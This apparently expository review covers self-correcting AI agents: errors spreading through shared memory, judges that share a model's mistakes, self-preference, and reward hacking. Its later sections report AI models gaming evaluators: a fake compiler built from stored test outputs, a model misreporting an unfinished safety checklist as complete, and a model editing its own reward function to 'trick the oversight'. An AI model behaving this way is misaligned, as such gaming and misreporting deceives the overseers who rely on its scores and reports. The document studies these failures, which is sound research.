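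When agents share a memory, one agent can treat another's mistake as evidence. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents write claims about fictional events into a common store, then questioned a reader that had no other source. When the store held one uncontradicted false claim, the reader repeated it 97% to 99% of the time across four models. When the store also held a true claim that contradicted the false one, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though it often gave both.

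*MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in an agent's memory and found the same dependence on other evidence. The false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when something did. Eighty percent of the planted errors were still there at the end of the conversation.

Filters that look for duplicates or inconsistencies don't solve this. Li and colleagues tested a memory system that merges repeated claims, and it mostly merged new copies of a falsehood into the copy it already had. A separate consistency check rejected at most 18% of the false claims, because the sources the agents cited did support them.

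Discarding all lessons would also discard useful ones. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents that had repaired a mistake and stored the lesson succeeded again 76.9% of the time when they next met the task, compared with 52.4% for agents that had only retried. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that shared their ExpeL rules and successful attempts reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. Sharing would presumably spread a false rule just as quickly.

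One compromise is to test a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues found in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) that lessons often help with similar tasks but do harm on tasks that only look similar, especially when the lesson is broad. In their system, the agent must state when a lesson applies and what it should improve. The system then tries the lesson on three sets of tasks: those it should help with, those chosen to reveal whether it is too general, and those the agent can already do. It stores the lesson only if the gain on the first set is large enough and the harm on the other two is small enough. If the lesson helps but is too broad, the agent gets one chance to narrow it. By their count, 3.6% of the lessons that passed were still harmful.

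An evaluator has to score these trials, and the procedure depends on its scores being right. If the faulty median test scored them, the lesson to take the lower middle number would pass.

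## When the evaluator shares the agent's errors, and why confidence rises

Many self-correcting agents use the same model to do the work and to check it. Both jobs depend on the same knowledge and the same reading of the task, so a mistake in one tends to appear in the other. For example, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter, and its tests contained the same error.

A judge that solves the task itself and compares answers will pass a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. If a model checks its own answers this way and gives the same answer every time, it passes everything, right or wrong, and J is 0. If its answers vary, the check catches occasional slips but usually passes the mistakes the model makes consistently.

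Using a different model as the judge helps less than you might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

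Kim and colleagues then graded models using another model's answers as the key. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so replacing one frontier judge with another may add little independence.

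### When a model knows better

A model can also miss an error in its own answer that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. In the simplest example, the model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3 but let the same statement stand in its own answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, moving the error from the user's message to the model's answer lowered the rate of correct final answers by an average of 64.5%.

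Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models had the necessary knowledge. Tsui blames their training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake partway through.

But Tsui had planted those errors, and many were easy to spot. When Tsui presented the models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Authorship therefore seems to explain only a small part of why models miss their real mistakes, and they may not know enough to catch the rest.

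*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied how authorship affected the ratings that ten models gave to actions such as code changes. In one comparison, a model reviewing code in a fresh conversation rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its own patch in the same response that produced it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn. Scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

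The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model it had written the patch made little difference, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Judging the patch in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy improvement, but it can't give the judge knowledge that the patch's author lacked.

### The essay-editing experiment

A shared conversation can also distort scores over several rounds. In July 2024, Pan, He and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays and models that are now old. One model played both author and judge, and both roles used the same rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it.

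Twenty-three human raters scored all the versions against the same rubric, with three raters per essay. No rater saw more than one version from the same series of revisions, so they couldn't reward an essay for having changed.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off well above the human raters' scores, which stalled and fell in the last round. This divergence is a case of in-context reward hacking. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising.

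GPT-3.5 wasn't just a generous judge. Pan and colleagues had it score each essay again in a separate conversation, without the earlier drafts and feedback, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see:

| | Judge sees 1 earlier round | Judge sees 3 earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Author sees 1 earlier round** | Judge scores too high | No significant gap |
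| **Author sees 3 earlier rounds** | No significant gap | Judge scores even further above the humans |

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same shortcuts because they were the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge in the separate conversation was also GPT-3.5 and didn't inflate its scores. A judge may give credit when it sees that the author made the changes it asked for, but this doesn't explain why the gap disappeared when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. With only 23 essays per setting, the experiment could also have missed a small but real gap.

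The experiment shows that the shared history mattered, but not how much the shared model mattered, because the author and judge were always the same model. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Some loops add another source of inflation. The loop in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) keeps a revision only if the model judges it better than the previous version. This rule would raise scores even if the judge were unbiased. Suppose the revisions don't change an essay's quality, and the judge's scores vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 point. After five revisions, the agent has kept the highest-scoring of six versions, and that score is about 1.3 points too high on average. If the judge scored that version again, the expected gain would be zero.

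### Current models in similar loops

Current models still overrate their own work, but revising usually also improves it. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model wrote complete projects and revised them twice, using grades and comments on 26 criteria. Each model also graded all seven models' work, including its own.

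When a model graded its own final project, its score was about 9 percentage points higher than the average score from the other graders. But scores rose from 59% to 76% on average over the three rounds, and they also rose when other models did the grading. This differs from the GPT-3.5 result, where the improvement showed up mostly in the judge's scores. But the other graders were also language models, so the comparison can't reveal a bias that all seven share.

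Feedback explains only part of the improvement. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained unusually much from feedback, the writers ended at 78% with feedback and 74% when they revised without it. When graders scored the same project again, their scores differed by almost 4 points on average, so a small rise from one round to the next could easily be noise.

Results were less favorable on a task with a checkable answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model read tables from documents, and a judge that did not have the correct tables guided their revision. On one dataset, 25 tables improved, 40 got worse and 34 stayed the same. On another, there was no clear change.

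### Do models favor their own output?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favorably than equally good output from other models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a particular test. They took the cases where the output had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked it as passing. Their measure is

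self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own output / false-pass rate on unrelated models' output.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts right, so its ratio of 20 is less serious than it sounds. A judge that rarely passes other models' failures can have a very high ratio while making few mistakes overall. GPT-5's own code also probably fails where GPT-5 misunderstands something, and it would miss those errors as a judge even if it didn't favor itself. On medical conversations, where the criteria leave more room for judgment, its ratio was 1.5.

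Other studies differ on how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only eight of 20 models favored their own output. Nine were biased against it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all, and three showed no clear bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern among the frontier models it used as judges.

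These differences probably reflect both the models and how self-preference was measured, since ranking answers side by side gives a model more chance to recognize its own. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in direct comparisons than in separate verdicts. A developer can't safely assume that a judge is or isn't biased toward its own answers without measuring the bias on the task at hand.

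### When asking more judges hurts

Following the majority verdict of several judges can reduce self-preference. In one of Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel from five model families reduced it but didn't eliminate it. But a majority can also pass wrong answers more reliably than a single judge does.

Suppose half of all answers are right and each judge passes 90% of the right ones. The table compares a case where each judge has a 30% chance of passing any given wrong answer with one where the chance is 70%.

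| | Each judge passes 30% of wrong answers | Each judge passes 70% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that a majority of nine passes | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Right answers that a majority of nine passes | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Share of passes that are right, one judge | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Share of passes that are right, majority of nine | 91.0% | 52.6% |

A majority vote reinforces whatever most judges already believe. It filters out wrong answers that fool only a minority of judges but accepts almost all wrong answers that fool most judges. Both kinds occur in practice, so the overall effect depends on the proportion of each.

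Iyengar gives the exact condition for harm. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that one judge passes, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares that a majority of k judges passes. The majority lowers the precision ceiling, the limit on success that false passes impose, when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Asking more judges hurts when it increases false passes by a larger factor than true passes, so a rise in false passes alone doesn't mean it hurts.

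Iyengar tested the condition with verdicts from eight language-model judges, comparing one vote with the majority of nine. Each vote came from a randomly chosen judge.

| | MATH-500, one vote | MATH-500, nine votes | GPQA, change from one vote to nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 50.7% | 53.4% | Multiplied by 0.75 |
| Right answers passed | 93.1% | 95.5% | Multiplied by 1.07 |

On MATH-500, false passes rose by a factor of 1.052 and true passes by 1.026, so the condition for harm held. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The nine votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling barely moved. Measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra votes mainly wasted computation.

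There was no such harm on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Most wrong answers there didn't win a majority of votes, and nine votes raised success by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer needs a sample of answers already marked right or wrong to find out which case applies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. If c is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

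effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c).

Here the correlation c was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/c, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

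Even a unanimous vote was much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent voting would imply 99.99%. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement as proof, including when developers use majority votes as training labels.

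### How much confidence a pass justifies

The same mistake can make a single agent too confident when it checks an answer several times. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the confidence each check justifies.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the agent's check passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. After one pass, the chance that the answer is right is

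(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70 = 77%.

Each independent pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. After five passes they are 1.5 × 2.25⁵, or about 86 to 1, a probability of 99%.

But if the later checks merely repeat the first verdict, they add no evidence. The correct confidence after five passes is still 77%, so an agent that counts the passes as independent is 22 percentage points too confident.

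Most real checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose one in five wrong answers contains a mistake the evaluator can't detect, so those answers always pass. The other wrong answers pass each check 25% of the time, independently, so 40% of all wrong answers still pass the first check. Right answers still pass each check 90% of the time, independently.

| Passes in a row | All checks independent | Some mistakes always pass | Every check repeats the first |
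|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 83% | 77% |
| 3 | 94% | 84% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | 77% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 72% | 77% |

In the middle case, a few repeated checks help because they catch mistakes that passed by luck. After that, each further pass lowers the probability that the answer is right, because a right answer fails one check in ten while an invisible mistake never fails. A long run of passes is therefore more typical of an invisible mistake than of a right answer.

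A language model doesn't calculate its confidence this way, so the example shows only what the model should believe. The example also applies to rechecking the same answer. If the agent revises the answer between checks, each new version has its own chance of being right.

### Does confidence rise in practice?

The evidence is mixed, and most experiments that track confidence through repeated self-correction used small models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, April 2025) had two models revise their answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The study calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

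The study measured *expected calibration error*. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on larger groups. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group. The paper reports that this error tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth round both models were right less often on the answers they were most confident about.

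This is evidence that overconfidence grew, but not necessarily that confidence did. If a model stays 80% confident while its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, its calibration error rises from 0.20 to 0.30. With the simplest prompt, Llama-2's accuracy did fall over the rounds. The DeepSeek-trained model's calibration error was also suspiciously high, apparently above 0.7. An overconfident model with an error that large must be right less than 30% of the time, when guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

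*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) measured stated confidence directly by asking four models to reconsider both their answers and their confidence over five rounds, with all the earlier rounds in the prompt. Qwen became more confident, Llama became less confident, and the two models with reasoning training mostly stayed steady. On average, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better on mathematics. Repeated self-criticism therefore affects confidence differently in different models, and may mostly exaggerate a tendency the model already has.

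Rising confidence can also be justified. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes questions that test for social bias, found that uncertainty and calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) both fell over repeated rounds of self-correction.

In discussions among several agents reported in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points when it was wrong. Agents that were wrong finished nearly 90% confident. The two increases may differ partly because the agents that were right started out more confident and had less room to rise. Even so, the confidence gap between right and wrong answers shrank by about 5 points, so confidence was a poorer guide to correctness after the discussion than before.

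For stronger models, the best evidence comes from coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes across several files of real software. Another copy of each model estimated the chance of success at several points during the work, and again after reading the finished patch. This copy could inspect the code but not run it.

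| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After reading the patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The models' confidence fell during the work and was high again once they had a finished patch to read. The drop was little help in predicting failure, because confidence fell by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. The finished patch didn't help the models tell success from failure either. Their final estimates scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates from before the work began did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

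In one task, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, it estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not find the exact name of the setting. After reading the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

These reviews took place in a fresh context, as did those in which Khullar and colleagues' model separated working patches from broken ones 99% of the time. The much weaker results here suggest that a fresh context isn't enough when the task is hard for the judge too. Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence, because both models overestimated success whoever had written the patch. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

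Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, made it less overconfident. It confidently predicted success for 45% of the failed patches, down from 72%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new prompt lowered its estimates of success by almost the same amount for working and broken patches, so the model became more cautious without getting better at spotting failures.

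## When the agent optimises the evaluator instead of the task

An evaluator's mistakes do more damage when the agent keeps trying, because every new attempt is another chance to find one. The agent needn't be looking for them. With the median function from the first section, a wrong program could pass in three ways:

- A *lucky pass*: the agent believes that an even-length list should return the lower middle number, and the tests happen to contain only odd-length lists.
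- A *steered pass*: a faulty test expects the lower middle number, and the failure messages lead the agent from the right program to the wrong one.
- A *deliberate exploit*: the agent reads the test file, sees that it contains five lists, and writes a program that looks up the five expected answers.

### Which of these is reward hacking?

Researchers define optimising the evaluator differently. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest measure, counting any amount by which an agent's score on hidden tests falls below its score on visible ones. This includes lucky passes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) requires the agent to discover an effective but unintended way to get the reward. This definition covers steered passes, because the agent doesn't have to know that the way is unintended.

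Other work looks for evidence that the exploit was deliberate. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit only if the agent's commands show what it was for, such as editing the program that collects the results. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, require a specific way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. They call any other undeserved pass "unearned". In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes systems that exploited scoring bugs while showing that they knew users wouldn't want this.

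| Source | Lucky pass | Steered pass | Deliberate exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| *AI Finds A Way* | Unclear | Counts | Counts |
| Luo, Luu and colleagues | Unearned only | Unearned, unless the agent knew | Counts |
| *OWE-Bench* | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless commands show the purpose | Counts, even if it fails |

The definitions also differ on whether the answer has to be wrong. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden acts as reward hacking, such as reading an expected answer from a file and hard-coding it, even when the submitted solution is correct. Two studies can therefore report very different hacking rates for the same runs.

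### Does an honest mistake count?

When an agent makes only one attempt, an unintended bug that weak tests miss doesn't seem to make its program a hack. In one case from Luo, Luu and colleagues, an agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested, and they passed, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing file that the grading criteria required. The agent still got full credit. Calling this hacking would lead developers to fix the agent when the grader was at fault.

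The objection is weaker when the agent revises its work in response to verdicts. The loop discards mistakes that fail and keeps those that pass, so it favors mistakes the evaluator misses even if the agent makes none of them deliberately. Developers can check for this without knowing what the agent intended. Suppose 10% of wrong first attempts pass. If the share stays at 10% on later attempts, the extra false passes come only from trying more often. If it climbs to 40% as the agent reads its feedback, on tasks that are equally hard, the feedback is steering the agent toward the evaluator's errors.

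In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of drift when six models revised their programs over several rounds and some of the tests were wrong. They had GPT-5 sort the harmful changes by type, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, 40–70% of these changes were "semantic drifting", where the new program broke the specification or solved a different problem. The models often inferred that they had misread the problem. Hard-coding was relatively rare for most models, though it made up about half the cases for one 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained further.

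Intent is harder to establish. As evidence for it, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites models that acknowledge a rule in their reasoning before they break it, and the finding that a model that hacks once almost always does so again. The reasoning is good evidence, but the repetition is weaker, because an agent that has misunderstood a rule will also break it every time. People also disagree about how to classify these cases. Two of the researchers behind the "unearned" label independently sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, hacks and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31.

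METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an OpenAI evaluation in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

### What reflection can uncover

NIST, the US standards agency, introduces reward hacking as a problem of reinforcement learning, in which rewards change a model's weights. The essay experiment in the previous section showed that it can also happen while the weights stay fixed. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) asked whether reflection could lead a model to a shortcut it would otherwise almost never try.

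They used five tasks from an earlier study, each more serious than the last:

| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Answer a philosophy question | Agreeing with the user's stated view |
| Rate a user's weak poems | Giving at least 3 out of 5 |
| Review a safety checklist with a warning in the file | Reporting that the unfinished checklist is complete, despite a note that the user will double-check |
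| Review the same checklist without the warning | Reporting that it is complete |
| Count the training episodes so far | Editing the function that calculates the model's own reward |

The model attempted a task and was shown its reward. If the reward was too low, it was prompted to reflect on how to improve, then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. This is close to Reflexion, except that the memory holds the full attempts as well as the reflections.

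On the checklist without the warning, GPT-4o-mini never misreported the result in more than 10,000 single attempts. With reflection, it did so in 2% of runs. For the three stronger models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. Extra tries alone can't explain this increase. The highest single-attempt rate that McKee-Reid and colleagues list for this task is 1.1%, for o1-mini, and ten independent attempts at that rate would include a misreported result only about 10% of the time. Stronger models also needed fewer rounds to misreport it. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini edited the reward function in any run.

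The 97% figure reflects what these models could be led to do, which may be far from what they would normally do. Misbehaving was the only way to get a high reward, so an honest agent would have kept failing and being prompted to do better. Some successful runs also involved no plan to deceive, as the model tried to finish the remaining checks itself even though the prompt said it was too late.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts, one task at a time, and tested it on the tasks it hadn't reached yet. In one version, the model produced each example in a single attempt, while in the other it could reflect and try up to five times. Both versions had the same limit on generated text.

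After training on examples found through reflection, the model edited its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. In one case, it wrote that the edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". No model trained on single attempts edited its reward function. But runs stopped early if they produced fewer than ten successful examples for a task, and only two reflection runs and one single-attempt run completed the training, which is too few to show that reflection makes trained models more likely to tamper. The results do strongly support the narrower conclusion that reflection finds high-scoring examples that single attempts miss, so anyone who trains on high-scoring examples will train on those too.

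### More engagement, more toxicity

A feedback loop can also do harm when the score is accurate. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a 2024 study led by Alexander Pan, had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. Simulated people supplied the judgments. The study is described by Pan and colleagues, the separate group that ran the essay experiment.

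Unlike the essay judge's inflated scores, the engagement score may have been accurate. People do engage with toxic posts, and the score didn't measure toxicity. A more accurate measure of engagement wouldn't reduce the toxicity and could increase it, because the loop would get better at finding whatever provokes people. The developer would have to measure toxicity as well, or forbid it.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the engagement score stands for. If the user wanted only engagement, the loop achieved it but harmed someone else. If the user wanted a popular account that people respect, engagement was a proxy for that goal, and the loop raised engagement while undermining the goal. Jane Pan and her colleagues prefer to treat this case as a side effect and reserve "reward hacking" for a gap between a score and what it is supposed to measure.

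### Programs that pass the visible tests

Researchers can measure such a gap more exactly in software, because they can hide some of the tests. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, and improves its program over many rounds. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might need all three in one query.

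The measure is

reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A reference program passes both sets for every task, so the two are compatible.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the average gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search methods. Stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap also tended to be larger on larger projects. According to the abstract, it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, but the body of the paper gives 27 and applies that figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Size was also a weak predictor, with an R² of 0.21 (1 would be a perfect fit).

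The worst failure came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex also wrote the exploit, but the search method, AIDE, selected that table over the better program by a simple rule, without any intent to cheat, because the table had the higher visible score.

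Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this failure wasn't deliberate but include it in the hacking gap.

The gap therefore also measures how hard it is to combine features, and which requirements the visible tests leave out. For example, a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision in a separate project passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, though nobody had optimized it against SpecBench. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Its own test suite had never checked for those. This is a proxy failure, but it's a stretch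 to say that anyone hacked the tests.

### What happens over 100 steps

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same four researchers, followed three models through up to 100 optimization steps. SpecBench reprints it in an appendix, so the earlier study's figures are easy to mistake for SpecBench's own.

In 43 of the tasks, the agent tried to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The agent could see how fast the kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into complete models and measured how fast those models trained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel got faster but training didn't, or if the kernel failed in the full model. By this standard, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations were hacks. In a second set of tasks, on algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing,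 the figure was 46.8%.

For the kernels, the percentage of reward hacking reported in the abstract grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The results section defines this percentage as the gap between success on the visible measure and success on the real one. For example, if 80% of tasks had a faster kernel and 22% had faster training, the gap would be 58 points. This gap isn't quite the same quantity as the 73.8%.

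Some of these "hacks" may have been legitimate improvements that were too small to matter. If a kernel takes 1% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, total training time falls by only 0.5%, which could disappear in measurement noise. Other changes were exploits, such as code that worked only for a narrow set of input sizes. The increase over time still means that later steps added many more visible gains than real ones. In SpecBench, too, the gap didn't go away with more steps, and in several settings it grew.

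### Weights, selection and prompts

It would be useful to know which way of optimizing a system against an evaluator is the most dangerous. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three: training the model's weights, selecting the best of several outputs, and revising a prompt or other stored text. Reflexion's memory falls under the third, and AIDE used the second when it chose the fake compiler.

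Changing a prompt can be enough to raise an evaluator's score without improving the agent's work. In an example from Wahi's earlier work, an automatic edit to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

Wahi compared the three methods using an invented case with only five possible outputs. It involves no language model, and every value can be calculated exactly.

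| Output | Chance at the start | True score | Score from proxy A | Score from proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Output c is the best. Proxy A is roughly right about the common outputs but greatly overrates the rare outputs d and e. Proxy B's large error is on output a, which is worthless and the most common.

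Selection is the easiest method to follow. The system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given output, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. That output is then the winner with probability

Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

Under proxy A, output c has F = 0.96 and G = 0.80, so with eight draws it wins 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸ = 55% of the time. The average true score rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight, then falls to 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000, while the proxy score rises throughout. The true score falls because, with that many draws, output e almost always turns up and wins.

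Wahi represents training by a flexible shift in the probabilities of all five outputs, and prompting by a limited shift in one fixed direction. The formulas give these average true scores, compared with 0.31 at the start:

| Method | Proxy A, highest point | Proxy A, strongest optimization | Proxy B, strongest optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
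| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Prompting looks safe under proxy A because its limited shift can't put all the probability on output e. Under proxy B, the same limit gives almost no protection, because the bad output was already common and a small shift was enough. Which method is most dangerous depends on where the evaluator's errors are and which outputs each method can reach.

It's tempting to think that a system is safe as long as it stays close to its original behavior. Wahi shows what this does guarantee. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old output probabilities, a standard measure of how far they have moved apart. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width M, then its average error can't change by more than

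M × √(d/2).

With M = 1 and d = 0.02, that is a change of at most 0.1. This is only an upper limit, and a system that moves further can still end up with a smaller error. In a second example, with three outputs, one policy moves about 20 times as far as another, but it moves away from the output that the evaluator overrates and has a smaller average error. The limit is also hard to apply to a reflecting agent, because even if a developer caps the length of the agent's notes, a single line can change its behavior a great deal.

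The five-output case shows what can happen, but it can't show how often real evaluators resemble proxy A or proxy B. The result also depends on treating prompting as a narrow shift, and real prompts may be far more flexible.

### Why intent matters for repairs

An evaluator can fail under optimisation even if the weights never change and the agent doesn't intend to exploit it. But the agent's intent affects what happens when someone repairs the evaluator.

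A steered agent follows its feedback, so Zhao and colleagues tried to improve that feedback by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task and barely changed on several others. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent couldn't satisfy so many connected requirements at once. More tests help when the agent could do the work but its feedback hadn't shown that the work was required. They would do little to stop an agent that stores the expected answers, because it could store the new ones too.

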